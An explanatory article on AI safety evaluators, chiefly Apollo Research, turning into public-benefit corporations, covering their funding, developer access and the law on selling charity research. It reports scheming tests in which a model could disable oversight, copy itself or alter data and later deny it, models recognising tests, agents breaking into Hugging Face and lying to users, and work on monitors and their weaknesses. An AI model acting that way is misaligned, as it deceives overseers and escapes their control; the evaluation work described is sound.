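# AI safety research groups that become public-benefit corporations and sell monitoring products

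## Who tests advanced AI for danger, and who pays for it

Apollo Research (2026), which tests advanced AI models for signs of deception, announced on 20 January that it was leaving the charity that housed it to become a public-benefit corporation (PBC). A PBC is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit. Apollo said it would keep testing models for the companies that build them and put more into research. A separate team would build and sell software that monitors AI systems while they work, starting with those that write code.

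Apollo is an evaluator, an organisation outside the AI developers that tests their models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta train the most capable models, often called frontier models. Evaluators are few and small. Most operate as nonprofits, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), perhaps the best known, has fewer than 50 full-time staff. They tend to specialise. METR measures how much an AI system can do on a computer without help, SecureBio looks at biological weapons, and Apollo looks at deception. Britain and the United States also run their own evaluators, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

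### What an evaluator does

Apollo mostly looks for scheming, in which an AI system appears to comply while covertly pursuing goals its developers or users did not intend. In one representative test, of the o1 model that OpenAI released in December 2024, testers placed the model in a simulated job and gave it a goal. Partway through, the model came across information showing that the people in charge wanted something different, so it could reach its goal only by working against them. The simulation allowed it to switch off the software overseeing it, copy itself elsewhere or alter data. Afterwards, the testers asked the model what had happened to see whether it would deny its actions.

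Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming*, which includes a running list of such tests, concludes that o1 could scheme in this basic way and did. The findings went into o1's system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model's abilities, risks and safeguards at release. In May 2025, Apollo found that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any frontier model Apollo had previously studied. In February 2026, it declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. In July 2026, it found no evidence that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it used for comparison.

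Passing a safety test is also weaker evidence that a model is safe than it used to be, because models increasingly tell tests apart from real use. Apollo Research calls this evaluation awareness, and in May 2026 it recorded the highest rate it had seen so far, in Meta's Muse Spark. Apollo has argued that a model that can both deceive and recognise a test could behave well during testing and differently in real use. It proposes giving testers deeper access, including "white-box" access, which lets them examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers.

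### Who grants the access

Anyone can test a model that is already on sale or free to download, and METR has tested the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen without involving their developers. Before a model is released, outsiders can test it only if the developer gives them access. This applies even to government bodies, which test OpenAI's models under voluntary agreements, as OpenAI explained in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

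What testers can find depends heavily on how much access they get. A finished product refuses many dangerous requests, which hides what the underlying model could do, so evaluators ask for versions with fewer safeguards. They also ask for the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, because a deceptive plan may show up only there. For its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received both, along with the final version of the model and OpenAI's updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and stated at the top of its published account that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the post.

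Those terms are normal. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company reviews assessors' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and includes excerpts from its contracts. Under these contracts, even an assessor's findings from using an unreleased model count as OpenAI's confidential information until OpenAI approves their release.

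In 2026 evaluators began asking for "embedded evaluators", who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's, during training as well as before release. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Apollo Research argued in September that nobody could have caught the problem by testing a finished model, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo concedes that inspecting training closely requires access to some of the most sensitive intellectual property in the world.

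Anthropic gave an outside evaluator the most access. In October 2026, it gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings. Its other evaluators get less access, and those on the lowest of its three tiers need its approval to publish.

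OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. In November the company signed up four groups, including Apollo, on narrower terms. Apollo's six staff may hold substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance, unless they involve OpenAI first, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. By early December the two sides were arguing in public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had reduced the evaluation to one part of a model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, answered that Meinke had misrepresented the offer and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither named a specific request that OpenAI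 had refused, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), so an outsider cannot tell which of them is right. The dispute does show that Apollo has to negotiate with OpenAI for the evidence it needs to evaluate the company.

### Where the money comes from

Donors were the first to fund groups that test advanced AI for danger. Apollo Research started in 2023 with eight researchers and engineers, some initial funding and an estimated shortfall of $1.4 million for its first year. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, later recommended $2,178,700 for its general support. METR still relies on donations, and it refuses any that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. Even with that restriction, CNBC put its new commitments at around $71 million over the six months to August 2026, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million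 in 2024. This suggests that an evaluator can grow without becoming a company. But Apollo chose to become one before most of that money arrived, and donors may not give as much to groups less well known than METR, the best known in the field.

Governments pay for their own institutes and buy some outside help. METR has a contract to advise the European AI Office, the European Union's AI regulator, on assessing the risk that humans lose control of AI systems, but the contract provides only a small part of METR's income.

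AI developers also pay for some outside testing. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or in free use of its models, and never makes payment depend on the results. METR accepts the free use but declines the cash. Apollo Research argued in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators deserve fair pay, as in any established industry, and that it would generally ask whoever commissions its work for the market rate. Apollo refuses pay that depends on the outcome, takes no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and accepts no work that would misrepresent its research. It also keeps staff with a financial interest in a company out of that company's evaluation.

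In a client-pays model, the party being tested pays the tester. The rules above address only part of the concern about this model, because they stop a developer from paying for a particular answer but not from hiring a different evaluator next time. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described the evaluator's fear to CNBC as "Is my business going to dry up?" Anthropic seems to accept the point. It pays the consultancy Accenture directly to evaluate it from inside, but says that in the long run funding should come from pooled or government sources.

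Apollo published its policy on fees two months before it announced that it was becoming a company, so it was already asking clients to pay market rates while it was in the nonprofit sector. The change of legal form brought in investors, who expect their shares to grow in value, and with them a plan to earn money from products. Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator that measures how well models do the work of particular industries, also raises money from investors. It announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026.

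### Charity, company and the form in between

A group's legal form partly determines which of these sources it can use. The details vary by country and by American state, but the main forms differ in who owns the group, who may take its profits, and whom its directors serve.

A charity's directors serve its charitable purpose. The charity may charge for its work and run a surplus, but the surplus has to go back into that purpose, and no founder, donor or director may keep it. Because a charity has no owners, it has no shares to sell, so it can accept a gift from an investor but cannot offer a stake in return.

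A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that legally houses somebody else's project, receives its donations and holds its assets. This lets a new group start work within weeks, without founding its own charity. The project is usually part of the sponsor in law, so it has no owners, nobody may take profits from it, and the sponsor's directors are responsible for it. Apollo began this way, under a charity called Rethink Priorities. The software and research that the staff produce generally belong to the sponsor, so the staff cannot simply take them to a new company.

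A public-benefit corporation (PBC) is much closer to an ordinary company than to a charity. Like an ordinary company, it is owned by shareholders, who may take profits as dividends or by selling their shares for more than they paid. But while the directors of an ordinary company run it for the shareholders' benefit, a PBC's directors must weigh the shareholders' interests alongside the public benefit in its charter.

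### AI agents and the software that watches them

Apollo sells a product for organisations that use AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to take actions, such as running commands or editing code, with little human input. This means an agent can take a bad action that a chatbot could only recommend to a programmer.

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to find out why a test keeps failing, then goes to lunch. The agent traces the failure to stale records in a database and issues a command to wipe the database, which would fix the problem. But the machine is set up to use the database that the whole company shares, so the command will erase every customer's orders.

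A monitoring product is software that reviews what an organisation's AI agents do and flags or stops harmful actions. Here it would check the agent's commands before they run. It would let the agent read files and run a test, but it would give the command to wipe the database a high danger score, block it, and leave an explanation for the programmer to review. Apollo Research's *Watcher is now self-serve* describes the company's monitor, Watcher, as working in roughly this way. The commercial argument for Watcher is that a programmer can supervise one agent directly, but a firm can't supervise hundreds that way. Apollo Research's *Apollo x Tailscale*, the February 2026 post that introduced Watcher, reports that the company had seen coding agents in real use delete data, open security holes, lie to their users, and go far beyond their instructions.

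The agent in the example made a careless mistake, like one an employee might make, and was not scheming. Customers will pay to prevent such mistakes whether or not they have heard of scheming. Apollo is betting that the same tools will also work on far more capable systems. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, calls this kind of product an "AGI safety product", meaning one that is profitable and also makes much more capable future AI safer. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what humans can.) If he is right, sales will fund the research, and records of agents at work will give the researchers something to study. But if the tools don't work on more capable systems, people who would otherwise study deception will have spent their time on customers' accidents.

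Selling Watcher also changes Apollo's relationship with AI developers. Watcher runs on top of Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, and Apollo evaluates both companies' models. Each company also has its own monitor. Apollo Research's *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI* reports that Apollo has run trials to find weaknesses in both monitors, so Apollo tests products that do much the same job as the one it sells. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. Watcher's customers are mainly firms that use agents, not the developers, so it is not clear that this objection applies to Watcher.

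Apollo's change therefore raises the questions of whether selling products advances the research or displaces it, and whether an organisation with something to sell can still judge the AI developers impartially.

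## Which safety groups became companies, and which stayed nonprofit

Few safety groups have converted from a charity into a company, as Apollo did. In a conversion, the whole working organisation moves into the company, including its staff, name and research. The only two known conversions in 2025 and 2026 are those of Apollo and Luthien, a much smaller group. Other safety companies are spin-outs, which someone starts alongside a charity that continues its own work. Many firms that sell safety tools never had a charity behind them.

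### Apollo Research

Apollo Research had publicly considered becoming a company since 2023, as it said in January 2026. In its 2023 launch post, it wrote that it intended to leave its fiscal sponsor, Rethink Priorities, within 6 to 12 months, and that it was considering both a nonprofit and a limited kind of for-profit, such as a public-benefit corporation. The choice would depend on how much donors gave and on whether Apollo could find a product that earned money and increased safety. A reader asked why Apollo had decided to be a nonprofit when audits would probably become lucrative, and Apollo answered that it hadn't decided.

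Apollo disclosed in 2023 that it might become a for-profit company, but it was much less keen on the idea then and saw it as a fallback. It worried that the for-profit path would create bad incentives, and it wasn't sure that a for-profit could fully serve the aim of reducing catastrophic risk. It wrote that, in an ideal world, donors or governments would pay for everything. If it did become a company, it said it would make sure that the law did not oblige it to maximise profit, and it would pick investors who shared its aims. It also had different products in mind. It mentioned paid audits, red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses) and interpretability tools (for studying a model's internal workings), but not monitoring AI agents.

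Donors covered the shortfall that Apollo had forecast for its first year. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research* lists a startup grant of $1,535,480 in June 2023. Apollo thought it could use another $7–10 million. By its first anniversary, according to Apollo Research (2024), it had seven philanthropic funders and two commercial contracts. It had also grown from 7 to 15 full-time staff in about eight months. But its leaders were spending a significant part of their time on fundraising, and Apollo lost candidates to industry because it couldn't match the salaries or make firm offers quickly enough.

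Apollo Research still lacked income predictable enough to plan around in December 2024, when its *18-month update* (2024) appeared. It was still looking for donors who would commit seven-figure sums every year, and its leaders were giving up research and management time to raise money. It had hired five more people, all of them its first choices, though it still described its salaries as uncompetitive. It had on average nine months of spending in reserve, and governments and AI developers were paying for some of its work, so it was not about to run out of money.

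At that point Apollo was still preparing to become an independent charity. The new Apollo Research AI Foundation had just gained nonprofit status in the United States, and Apollo planned to leave its sponsor in the first quarter of 2025. Thirteen months after that update, Apollo announced that it was leaving its sponsor to become a PBC. It did not explain in the announcement what had happened to the earlier plan. Apollo's chief executive has written that the group thought a good deal during 2025 about whether a safety product could work, so it probably changed its plan that year.

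Apollo's stated reasons in 2026 were about growth, and it did not mention the trouble with fundraising. Demand for its research and evaluations was rising quickly, and it expected to struggle to meet it as a nonprofit. It also expected frontier AI safety to become a large market, which it wanted to help shape.

In *The case for AGI safety products*, a personal post published alongside the announcement, Hobbhahn (2026) made the financial argument in more detail. He reasoned that companies spend roughly 5–10% of their IT budgets on security and might come to spend similarly on AI safety. He also expected AI systems to do more of the safety research, which takes a lot of computing power. Extrapolating, he thought one could spend $10–100 million on computing for such work in 2026 or 2027. Donors could provide that money, but he guessed that venture capital moves faster.

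This argument supports only part of the change. Investors have a reason to pay for computing that leads to a product, but much less reason to pay for findings that anyone can use for free. Hobbhahn accepted this. In his best case, donors would fund the scaling that mainly produces research, and investors would fund the scaling that has a business case. Apollo has kept both sources of funding. It said philanthropy would continue to support its governance work and some of its research, so it still needs donors, though for a smaller share of its work.

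Apollo raised money from investors to fund the product. The venture firm 50Y led the seed round, a young company's first substantial sale of shares. The other investors were Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures, Common Metal, SAIF, Ocean Investment, Progress Fund, and three individuals, Srikar Varadaraj, Sarah Meyohas and Bryan Johnson. Apollo said that investors had offered more than it accepted, but it did not say how much it raised, so the round cannot be compared with the earlier grants.

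Grant money had also paid for some of the early work on monitors. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Apollo as one of 11 recipients sharing more than $5 million. Apollo's project was to build "black box" monitors, which check what an AI agent writes and does for signs of scheming, without looking inside the model. The new company later bought intellectual property from the nonprofit at a price based on an outside valuation.

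By May 2026, Apollo's monitoring team had a research half and a product half, according to Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026). Apollo had opened a three-person office in San Francisco, which it hoped to expand to more than ten people by the end of the year, and was about to open an office in Washington for its policy work.

### Luthien

Luthien's reasons were more practical. Its founder, Jai Dhyani, a former machine-learning engineer at Meta, had sought small donations through Manifund, a website where donors fund individual projects. Dhyani wanted to build usable tools from research on AI control, which means methods that prevent an AI system from doing harm even if it is trying to. Dhyani was the whole team at the time, and thought that a total above $100,000 might be enough to hire a third person. Dhyani also thought one of the most likely causes of failure was that the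 tools might not be useful enough to justify the expense, delay and complexity for users, which paying customers can judge better than donors.

In early 2026 Luthien announced that it was becoming a public-benefit corporation registered in Delaware. It had won a place in the January-to-April program at Seldon Lab, a San Francisco startup accelerator, which required participants to be for-profit. Luthien also complained that grants came too slowly for a market in which programmers were quickly adopting coding agents, and it wanted to have products ready for them. Finally, the IRS had still not ruled on whether donations to Luthien were tax-deductible.

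The missing ruling mattered because donors' tax deduction is one of the main financial advantages of being a charity. Carol calculates in *Don't default to nonprofit*, an essay for Manifund, that the deduction lets a donor who pays tax at 37% give 1/(1 − 0.37), or about 1.59, times as much at the same cost to themselves. While Luthien waited for the ruling, it could neither sell shares nor offer donors this advantage.

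Carol says groups that rely on donations typically go 3 to 12 months between fundraising rounds, so Seldon Lab's entire programme could fit between two rounds. A colleague of Carol's at Manifund describes "funder chicken", in which two donors each ask why the other isn't paying, and the project waits for weeks or months. Manifund earns its income from a fee on donations and has had this problem with its own projects, so it isn't a neutral source, but its account matches what Apollo reported in 2024.

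Luthien's change from nonprofit to company was simpler than Apollo's. The founders had assigned their work directly to the new company when they set it up, so it had nothing to buy from the nonprofit, and they settled with existing donors case by case. Luthien's statement is on a web page separate from its main site, and parts of it are tentative, so the details may have changed.

Hobbhahn has proposed that funders pay researchers for six months to find out whether their work could become a safety product. The researchers would pick a legal form only after that, and the money would become either shares or a donation. He named the accelerator Seldon Lab among the programmes that come close to this. By Luthien's account, though, the accelerator accepted only companies, so Luthien had to choose its legal form before it could learn much about whether anyone would buy its product.

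### Humane Intelligence and the charity that carried on

Humane Intelligence split into a nonprofit and a public-benefit corporation (PBC). It began in 2022 as Bias Buccaneers and specialised in "bias bounties", contests that reward people for finding unfair behaviour in AI systems. It also ran large public red-teaming events, including one at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023. In 2025 its co-founder Rumman Chowdhury stepped down as chief executive of the nonprofit and formed the PBC under the same name, according to Humane Intelligence's *Our History & Milestones*.

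The nonprofit continued under an interim director, Mala Kumar, and kept raising money for its bounties, events and a red-teaming application. In October 2025 Partnership on AI, an association of companies and civil-society groups, added it to its website as "Humane Intelligence Nonprofit". Tech Policy Press' *Rumman Chowdhury* describes the company as building infrastructure for evaluating generative AI. Its work is therefore similar to Apollo's testing, but it does not compete with Watcher. Bias is also a different concern from scheming, so whether Humane Intelligence counts as a safety group depends on how broadly one uses the term.

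A spin-out of this kind leaves donors with the organisation they funded, although it may have lost its best-known person. Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant, also came out of a nonprofit. Carol notes that Elicit and Apollo both gave the ability to grow as their reason.

This count of safety groups excludes OpenAI, whose restructuring is far better known, because it builds frontier models. OpenAI became a PBC in October 2025. Its nonprofit parent, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control through its power to appoint every director (Fortune, 2026).

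### Companies from the start

Most of Apollo's competitors in monitoring did not need to convert. White Circle, a company in Paris, makes software that checks what passes between a firm's users and its AI models against the firm's own rules. It had raised $11 million by May 2026, according to Fortune's *White Circle raises $11 million to stop AI models from going rogue* (2026). Its backers include Romain Huet, OpenAI's head of developer experience, and Durk Kingma, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at Anthropic.

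Other founders with an interest in safety chose the PBC form at the outset. Someone from one such start-up, Fulcrum Research, commented under Hobbhahn's post that no investor in its seed round had seemed to care that it was a PBC, and believed the same was true of Theorem Labs. These two young companies are limited evidence that a PBC charter does little to deter early investors, and that Apollo could have raised its seed round as an ordinary company and did not have to become a PBC to get the money.

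### The groups that stayed nonprofit

Most evaluators are still nonprofits, and so are most other safety groups. The essay *Why AI safety should be for profit* lists METR, Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Alignment Research Center as nonprofits. Transluce, which builds tools for understanding and testing AI systems, and FAR.AI, a research group that also tests models, are nonprofits too.

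Groups that stay nonprofit have no need to announce why, so their reasons must be inferred mostly from what they do and from the wider argument. One likely reason is that the largest, including METR, can raise enough money as nonprofits. Redwood Research, which did much of the early work on AI control and helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, was Apollo's early funder. The grant is more than three times what White Circle raised from investors. However, Stan also reports that the next wave of such donations depends on the stock-market listings of two AI companies, so a nonprofit's income can also rise and fall with the industry it watches.

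New groups still form as nonprofits. Five days before Apollo's announcement, OpenAI's former policy chief Miles Brundage launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) describes its purpose as promoting outside audits of frontier models and helping to set standards for them. Few customers would pay for standards work, because everyone benefits from a good standard whether or not they paid for it.

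Sampura Research planned to develop a product without becoming a company. Two former Google researchers were setting it up as a nonprofit in August 2026 to build a "judge", a system that helps companies catch AI models exploiting loopholes and passes uncertain cases to a human. They had raised $6.5 million, with another $4.2 million pledged, according to NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models*.

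Whether others should follow Apollo depends partly on how easily they will be able to raise donations. Carol argues that a company's greater chance of becoming very large outweighs a charity's tax advantage. If being a company adds a 10% chance of growing tenfold, the organisation's expected size rises by 90%, compared with the 59% that deductible donations are worth. The 10% is only an illustration, and at 6% the two options would be about even.

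A staff member of the grantmaker Longview, replying in a personal capacity, thought Carol had underrated how much new money is coming, which may make this the easiest time in history to found an ambitious nonprofit. Carol answered that grantmakers may be slow because they fear funding harmful or poor projects, and that more money would not fix that. Redwood's grant doesn't settle the disagreement, because Redwood was already well established. Sampura's funding is better evidence for the optimistic view, because Sampura had barely started.

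Evaluators that stayed nonprofit have also kept their access to AI developers. OpenAI signed up Apollo, METR, Transluce and the start-up Goodfire in November 2026. Two of the four are nonprofits, though ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* calls them all companies. METR got two separate assessments to run, and Apollo got one.

| Organisation | Date | Old form | New form | Money raised | Product or main work |
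|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | January 2026 | Project under a fiscal sponsor | PBC | Seed round led by 50Y, amount undisclosed | Watcher, a monitor for coding agents |
| Luthien | Early 2026 | Nonprofit awaiting a tax ruling | PBC | Not stated | Control tools for coding agents |
| Humane Intelligence | 2025 | Nonprofit, which continues | Separate PBC | Not stated | Infrastructure for evaluating generative AI |
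| White Circle | Funding announced May 2026 | None | Company from the start | $11 million | Software that checks what goes into and out of AI models |
| Sampura Research | August 2026 | None | Nonprofit from the start | $6.5 million, plus $4.2 million pledged | A "judge" that combines AI and human review |
| Redwood Research | No change | Nonprofit | Nonprofit | $36 million grant | Research on AI control |
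| METR | No change | Nonprofit | Nonprofit | About $71 million in commitments over six months | Evaluations of frontier models |

"Conversion" is a loose word for what Apollo and Luthien did, because neither charity itself became a company. In both cases, the people and the work moved to a company and the old legal entity remained. Apollo's nonprofit still existed in January 2026, with money left to spend on its original purpose and its future undecided. Luthien's founders set up a new company and made it their main operating entity.

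Luthien summarised Apollo's steps in its own statement and said it was following a similar approach, so the two cases are not independent examples of a trend. Both groups build tools for coding agents, and they became companies within months of each other, while businesses were rapidly adopting those agents. The two cases are some evidence that this market draws safety groups into business, but very little evidence about whether safety groups in general are leaving the nonprofit sector.

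## How research owned by a charity passes to a company

A charity generally owns what its staff produce, so staff who leave to start a company have to buy the charity's code, data and name or do without them. If the buyers are insiders, US tax law requires them to pay a fair price, which is hard to work out for research that has never earned much money.

### Who owned Apollo's work

A sponsored project is usually part of its sponsor in law, so it cannot sign contracts itself. Apollo's sponsor is Rethink Priorities, a California nonprofit. Rethink Priorities' *Consolidated Financial Statements & Independent Auditor's Report* (2025) explains that the sponsor sometimes has "variance power" over a project's money, which means that it legally owns the money and has the final say over its use. In those cases, Rethink Priorities counts the project as one of its own programmes. Its accounts for the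 end of 2024 include $1,938,314 that donors had earmarked for Apollo, so by its own rules it owned that money. Apollo Research also told donors that their gifts would go to Rethink Priorities, which would assign all of the money to Apollo.

In both Britain and the United States, an employer usually owns the software its employees write as part of their jobs, unless a contract provides otherwise. Rethink Priorities set up a British subsidiary in 2023 to employ people living in Britain. Apollo worked from London, so that subsidiary may have been the first owner of much of Apollo's code. The sponsor was closely involved in staffing its projects. According to Impala's *Rethink Priorities*, it took on 71 people for those projects, recruited 42 of them itself, and handled 20 visa applications.

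The sponsor would normally also own the project's name and sign its contracts. The new company could take over an agreement with an AI developer if the sponsor transferred it, usually with the developer's consent. Otherwise, the company would have to negotiate a new one.

Apollo has not published a list of what it bought. Apollo Research said it hired a firm to value the intellectual property it "wanted to transfer", so the transfer may not have included everything. Papers and code that Apollo had already released would be worth little to a buyer, because anyone can use them. The valuable parts would be what it had kept private, such as unpublished tests and early monitoring software.

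It is unclear which charity sold the research, because Apollo said it had paid "the non-profit entity" but did not name it. The seller could be Rethink Priorities or the Apollo Research AI Foundation, the charity through which Apollo had earlier planned to become independent. The nonprofit's future was undecided, which fits the Foundation better, because Rethink Priorities spent about $20 million in 2024 and had many other projects. If the Foundation was the seller, Rethink Priorities must have passed the research to it first.

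Luthien says it had nothing to buy because its founders had assigned their work directly to the company. But founders can assign only what they own, and the nonprofit may have first owned any code they wrote as its employees or under a grant that gave the nonprofit the results. Luthien does not say who owned the work its founders did before they set up the company.

### Why a charity cannot give its research away

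A US charity keeps its tax exemption only if it serves charitable purposes and none of its earnings go to insiders. Selling an asset to an insider for less than it is worth has much the same effect as paying them the difference.

The IRS, the US tax authority, calls such a sale an excess-benefit transaction. The IRS's *Intermediate sanctions* defines this as a deal in which a charity directly or indirectly gives a "disqualified person" more than it gets back. The usual measure is fair market value, the price a willing buyer and a willing seller would agree on if neither were under pressure to trade and both knew the relevant facts reasonably well. Because the definition includes indirect benefits, founders cannot avoid it simply by having their new company make the purchase.

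A disqualified person is anyone who could exercise substantial influence over the charity at any time in the previous five years. *Key Legal Considerations in Nonprofit Spinout Transactions* (Santos, Irvin and Rajiyah, 2025) lists founders, directors, substantial donors and their families among them. A manager who runs one part of the charity can also count, if that part makes up a substantial portion of its activities or assets. The leaders of a sponsored project could therefore be disqualified persons even if they have no role in the sponsor's wider management. The money held for Apollo was about 13% of Rethink Priorities' net assets at the end of 2024, so it is debatable whether Apollo's leaders would have counted as disqualified persons there. If the Foundation was the seller and they ran it, they almost certainly would have.

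The insider pays most of the penalty. Adler & Colvin (2017), a law firm that advises nonprofits, gives the example of a charity that pays an insider $150,000 in a deal where the fair price was $100,000. The insider owes the IRS 25% of the $50,000 excess, or $12,500, and must repay the excess to the charity with interest. An insider who fails to repay in time owes a further tax of 200% of the excess, or $100,000. The IRS can also tax managers who approved the deal knowing that it overpaid the insider (Nonprofit Law Blog, *Private Benefit Rules*). It may revoke the charity's tax exemption in addition to imposing these taxes, or instead of imposing them (IRS, *7.27.30 Taxes on Excess Benefit Transactions*).

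A charity can also lose its exemption by benefiting private parties too much, even if they are not insiders. The IRS warned in its final rules of 2008 that this can happen even when a deal is at fair market value. The benefit has to be substantial, and more than a side effect of the charity's proper work. If a charity spent its donations building a product for one company and then sold it to that company at a fair price, the IRS might reasonably ask whose purposes the charity had been serving. Apollo's early work on monitors, some of which a grant paid for, is easier to defend, because research into how to catch a scheming agent serves a safety charity's purpose whether or not anyone later sells a monitor.

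### Who agrees to the sale

The founders are usually on both sides of the deal, because they run the project that is selling and will own part of the company that is buying. Santos and colleagues therefore recommend that the charity form a special committee of directors who confirm that they will not join the company or have a financial interest in it. Directors with an interest may give their views but should stay out of the negotiation and the vote. If nobody on the disinterested side has experience of such deals, the charity can hire a consultant to negotiate.

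The IRS presumes that a charity sold its research at a fair price if disinterested directors approved the price, relied on suitable evidence of what comparable property is worth, and recorded their reasons at the time. To challenge the price, the IRS has to produce evidence that it was unfair.

Apollo has not said who approved the sale on the charity's behalf. Ought, the nonprofit that built the research assistant Elicit, was more open when it sold its intellectual property to a new public-benefit corporation in 2023. Ought (2023) named the three directors who made the decision: Owain Evans, Paul Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt. It said they had no conflicts of interest in the new company and had an independent valuation and advice from nonprofit lawyers.

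Directors with no stake in the buyer can still depend on someone who has one. Siviq's *Ought Inc* reproduces the charity's tax return for the year to February 2023. The return lists Andreas Stuhlmüller, then Ought's chief executive, as the charity's sole member, with the exclusive right to elect its directors and to vote on any sale of substantially all its assets. Stuhlmüller went on to lead Elicit, the buyer. Unless Ought changed this arrangement before the sale, he had the power to elect the seller's directors.

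### Putting a price on early research

A valuer can start from the cost of recreating the research, the prices other buyers have paid for similar work, or the income the research is likely to earn. Costs are fairly easy to add up, since they are mostly salaries, but they are a poor guide to value because an expensive project may produce nothing useful and a cheap one may become the basis of a large business. Comparable sales would be better evidence, but very few AI safety groups have sold their research and the buyers seldom publish the price, so the valuer has to rely on forecasts of earnings.

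One common method asks how much the company would have to pay in royalties if it licensed the research instead of owning it. The valuer forecasts the product's revenue for each year and multiplies it by a royalty rate. The valuer then reduces each year's royalty by a discount rate, because money that might arrive in three years is worth less than money in hand, and the rate for a young company is steep because it may well fail. The formula for each year is:

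value today = revenue × royalty rate ÷ (1 + discount rate)^number of years

The following example is invented and is not based on Apollo's figures. It uses a royalty rate of 5% and a discount rate of 30%.

| Year | Forecast revenue | Royalty | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 million | $100,000 | $76,923 |
| 2 | $5 million | $250,000 | $147,929 |
| 3 | $10 million | $500,000 | $227,583 |
| Total | $17 million | $850,000 | $452,435 |

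The company would pay about $452,000. If the valuer expected five times as much revenue, the price would be about $2.26 million. Before the product has customers, it is very hard to tell which forecast is more accurate.

A royalty rate of 10% would double the price. A discount rate of 20% would raise the original price to about $546,000, and a rate of 50% would lower it to about $326,000. The example assumes that the research is worth nothing after the third year. Two more years of revenue at $10 million a year would add about $310,000. A valuer could defend any of these choices, so one honest valuer's price could easily be several times another's.

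If the company pays $452,000 and the higher forecast was correct, its shareholders have bought research worth $2.26 million for a fifth of its value, and the charity has $1.81 million less to spend on its mission. Those shareholders are the investors, the founders and any staff who own shares. Critics complained about similar gains when Britain sold the defence research business QinetiQ. If the price is too high, the charity gains at the shareholders' expense, which matters much less under charity law.

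The people who gain from a low price may also supply the forecasts, because they know the product best. But they have a reason to give investors optimistic forecasts, so a charity's directors could ask to see those too. Investors' offers are also useful evidence. The surplus of offers in Apollo's seed round suggests that investors thought the company was valuable, though they were also paying for its staff and plans. Apollo's announcement does not make clear whether the valuer worked for the buyer or the seller.

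A sale isn't unlawful just because the price later looks like a bargain. Fair market value depends on what a buyer and seller could reasonably have known on the day of the sale. This protects founders who paid an honest price and then did well, but it also makes a low valuation hard to challenge, because a high forecast may have looked implausible at the time.

Valuers also have to decide how to account for the staff. A charity can't sell its employees, who are free to resign and join the new company. Yet a research group's team may be worth more than its code, and Santos and colleagues include employees among the things a buyer pays for when buying a whole business. The only payment Apollo mentioned was for intellectual property. If the company paid nothing for the value of an experienced team that already worked together, its shareholders got that value for free, although it is hard to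 see how the charity could have kept the team if the staff wanted to leave.

### What the charity receives

The company may pay in cash, in shares, with a promise to pay later, or with part of its future revenue. It could also license some of the research back to the charity. A charity that takes cash knows how much it is getting. Taking shares instead partly addresses the uncertainty in the example above, because the charity gets part of the gain if the valuer's forecast was too low, but it loses out if the company fails.

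Ought took shares in Elicit. Its assets were $1.96 million in February 2024, five months after it announced the sale, according to ProPublica's *Ought Inc*. A year later they were $10.1 million. Siviq lists income of $8.19 million and expenses of only $43,510 for that year. The shares may explain the increase, but so could a large donation, and Siviq does not give the source of the income.

Apollo has not disclosed the price, the name of the valuer, or whether it paid in cash or in shares. None of the five posts that Apollo Research added to its blog between the announcement and 1 October 2026 is about the sale or the nonprofit's plans. Outsiders therefore know that Apollo followed a recognised procedure, but they can't check the result.

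Tax filings may eventually reveal more. A charity reports disposing of more than 25% of its net assets on the IRS's *Schedule N (Form 990)* (2024). Based on Rethink Priorities' accounts for the end of 2024, the research would have had to be worth more than about $3.8 million to reach that threshold. The Foundation was probably much smaller, so it would be more likely to have to report the sale. Filings can be slow. Ought signed its return for the year to February 2023 nearly eleven months after the year ended.

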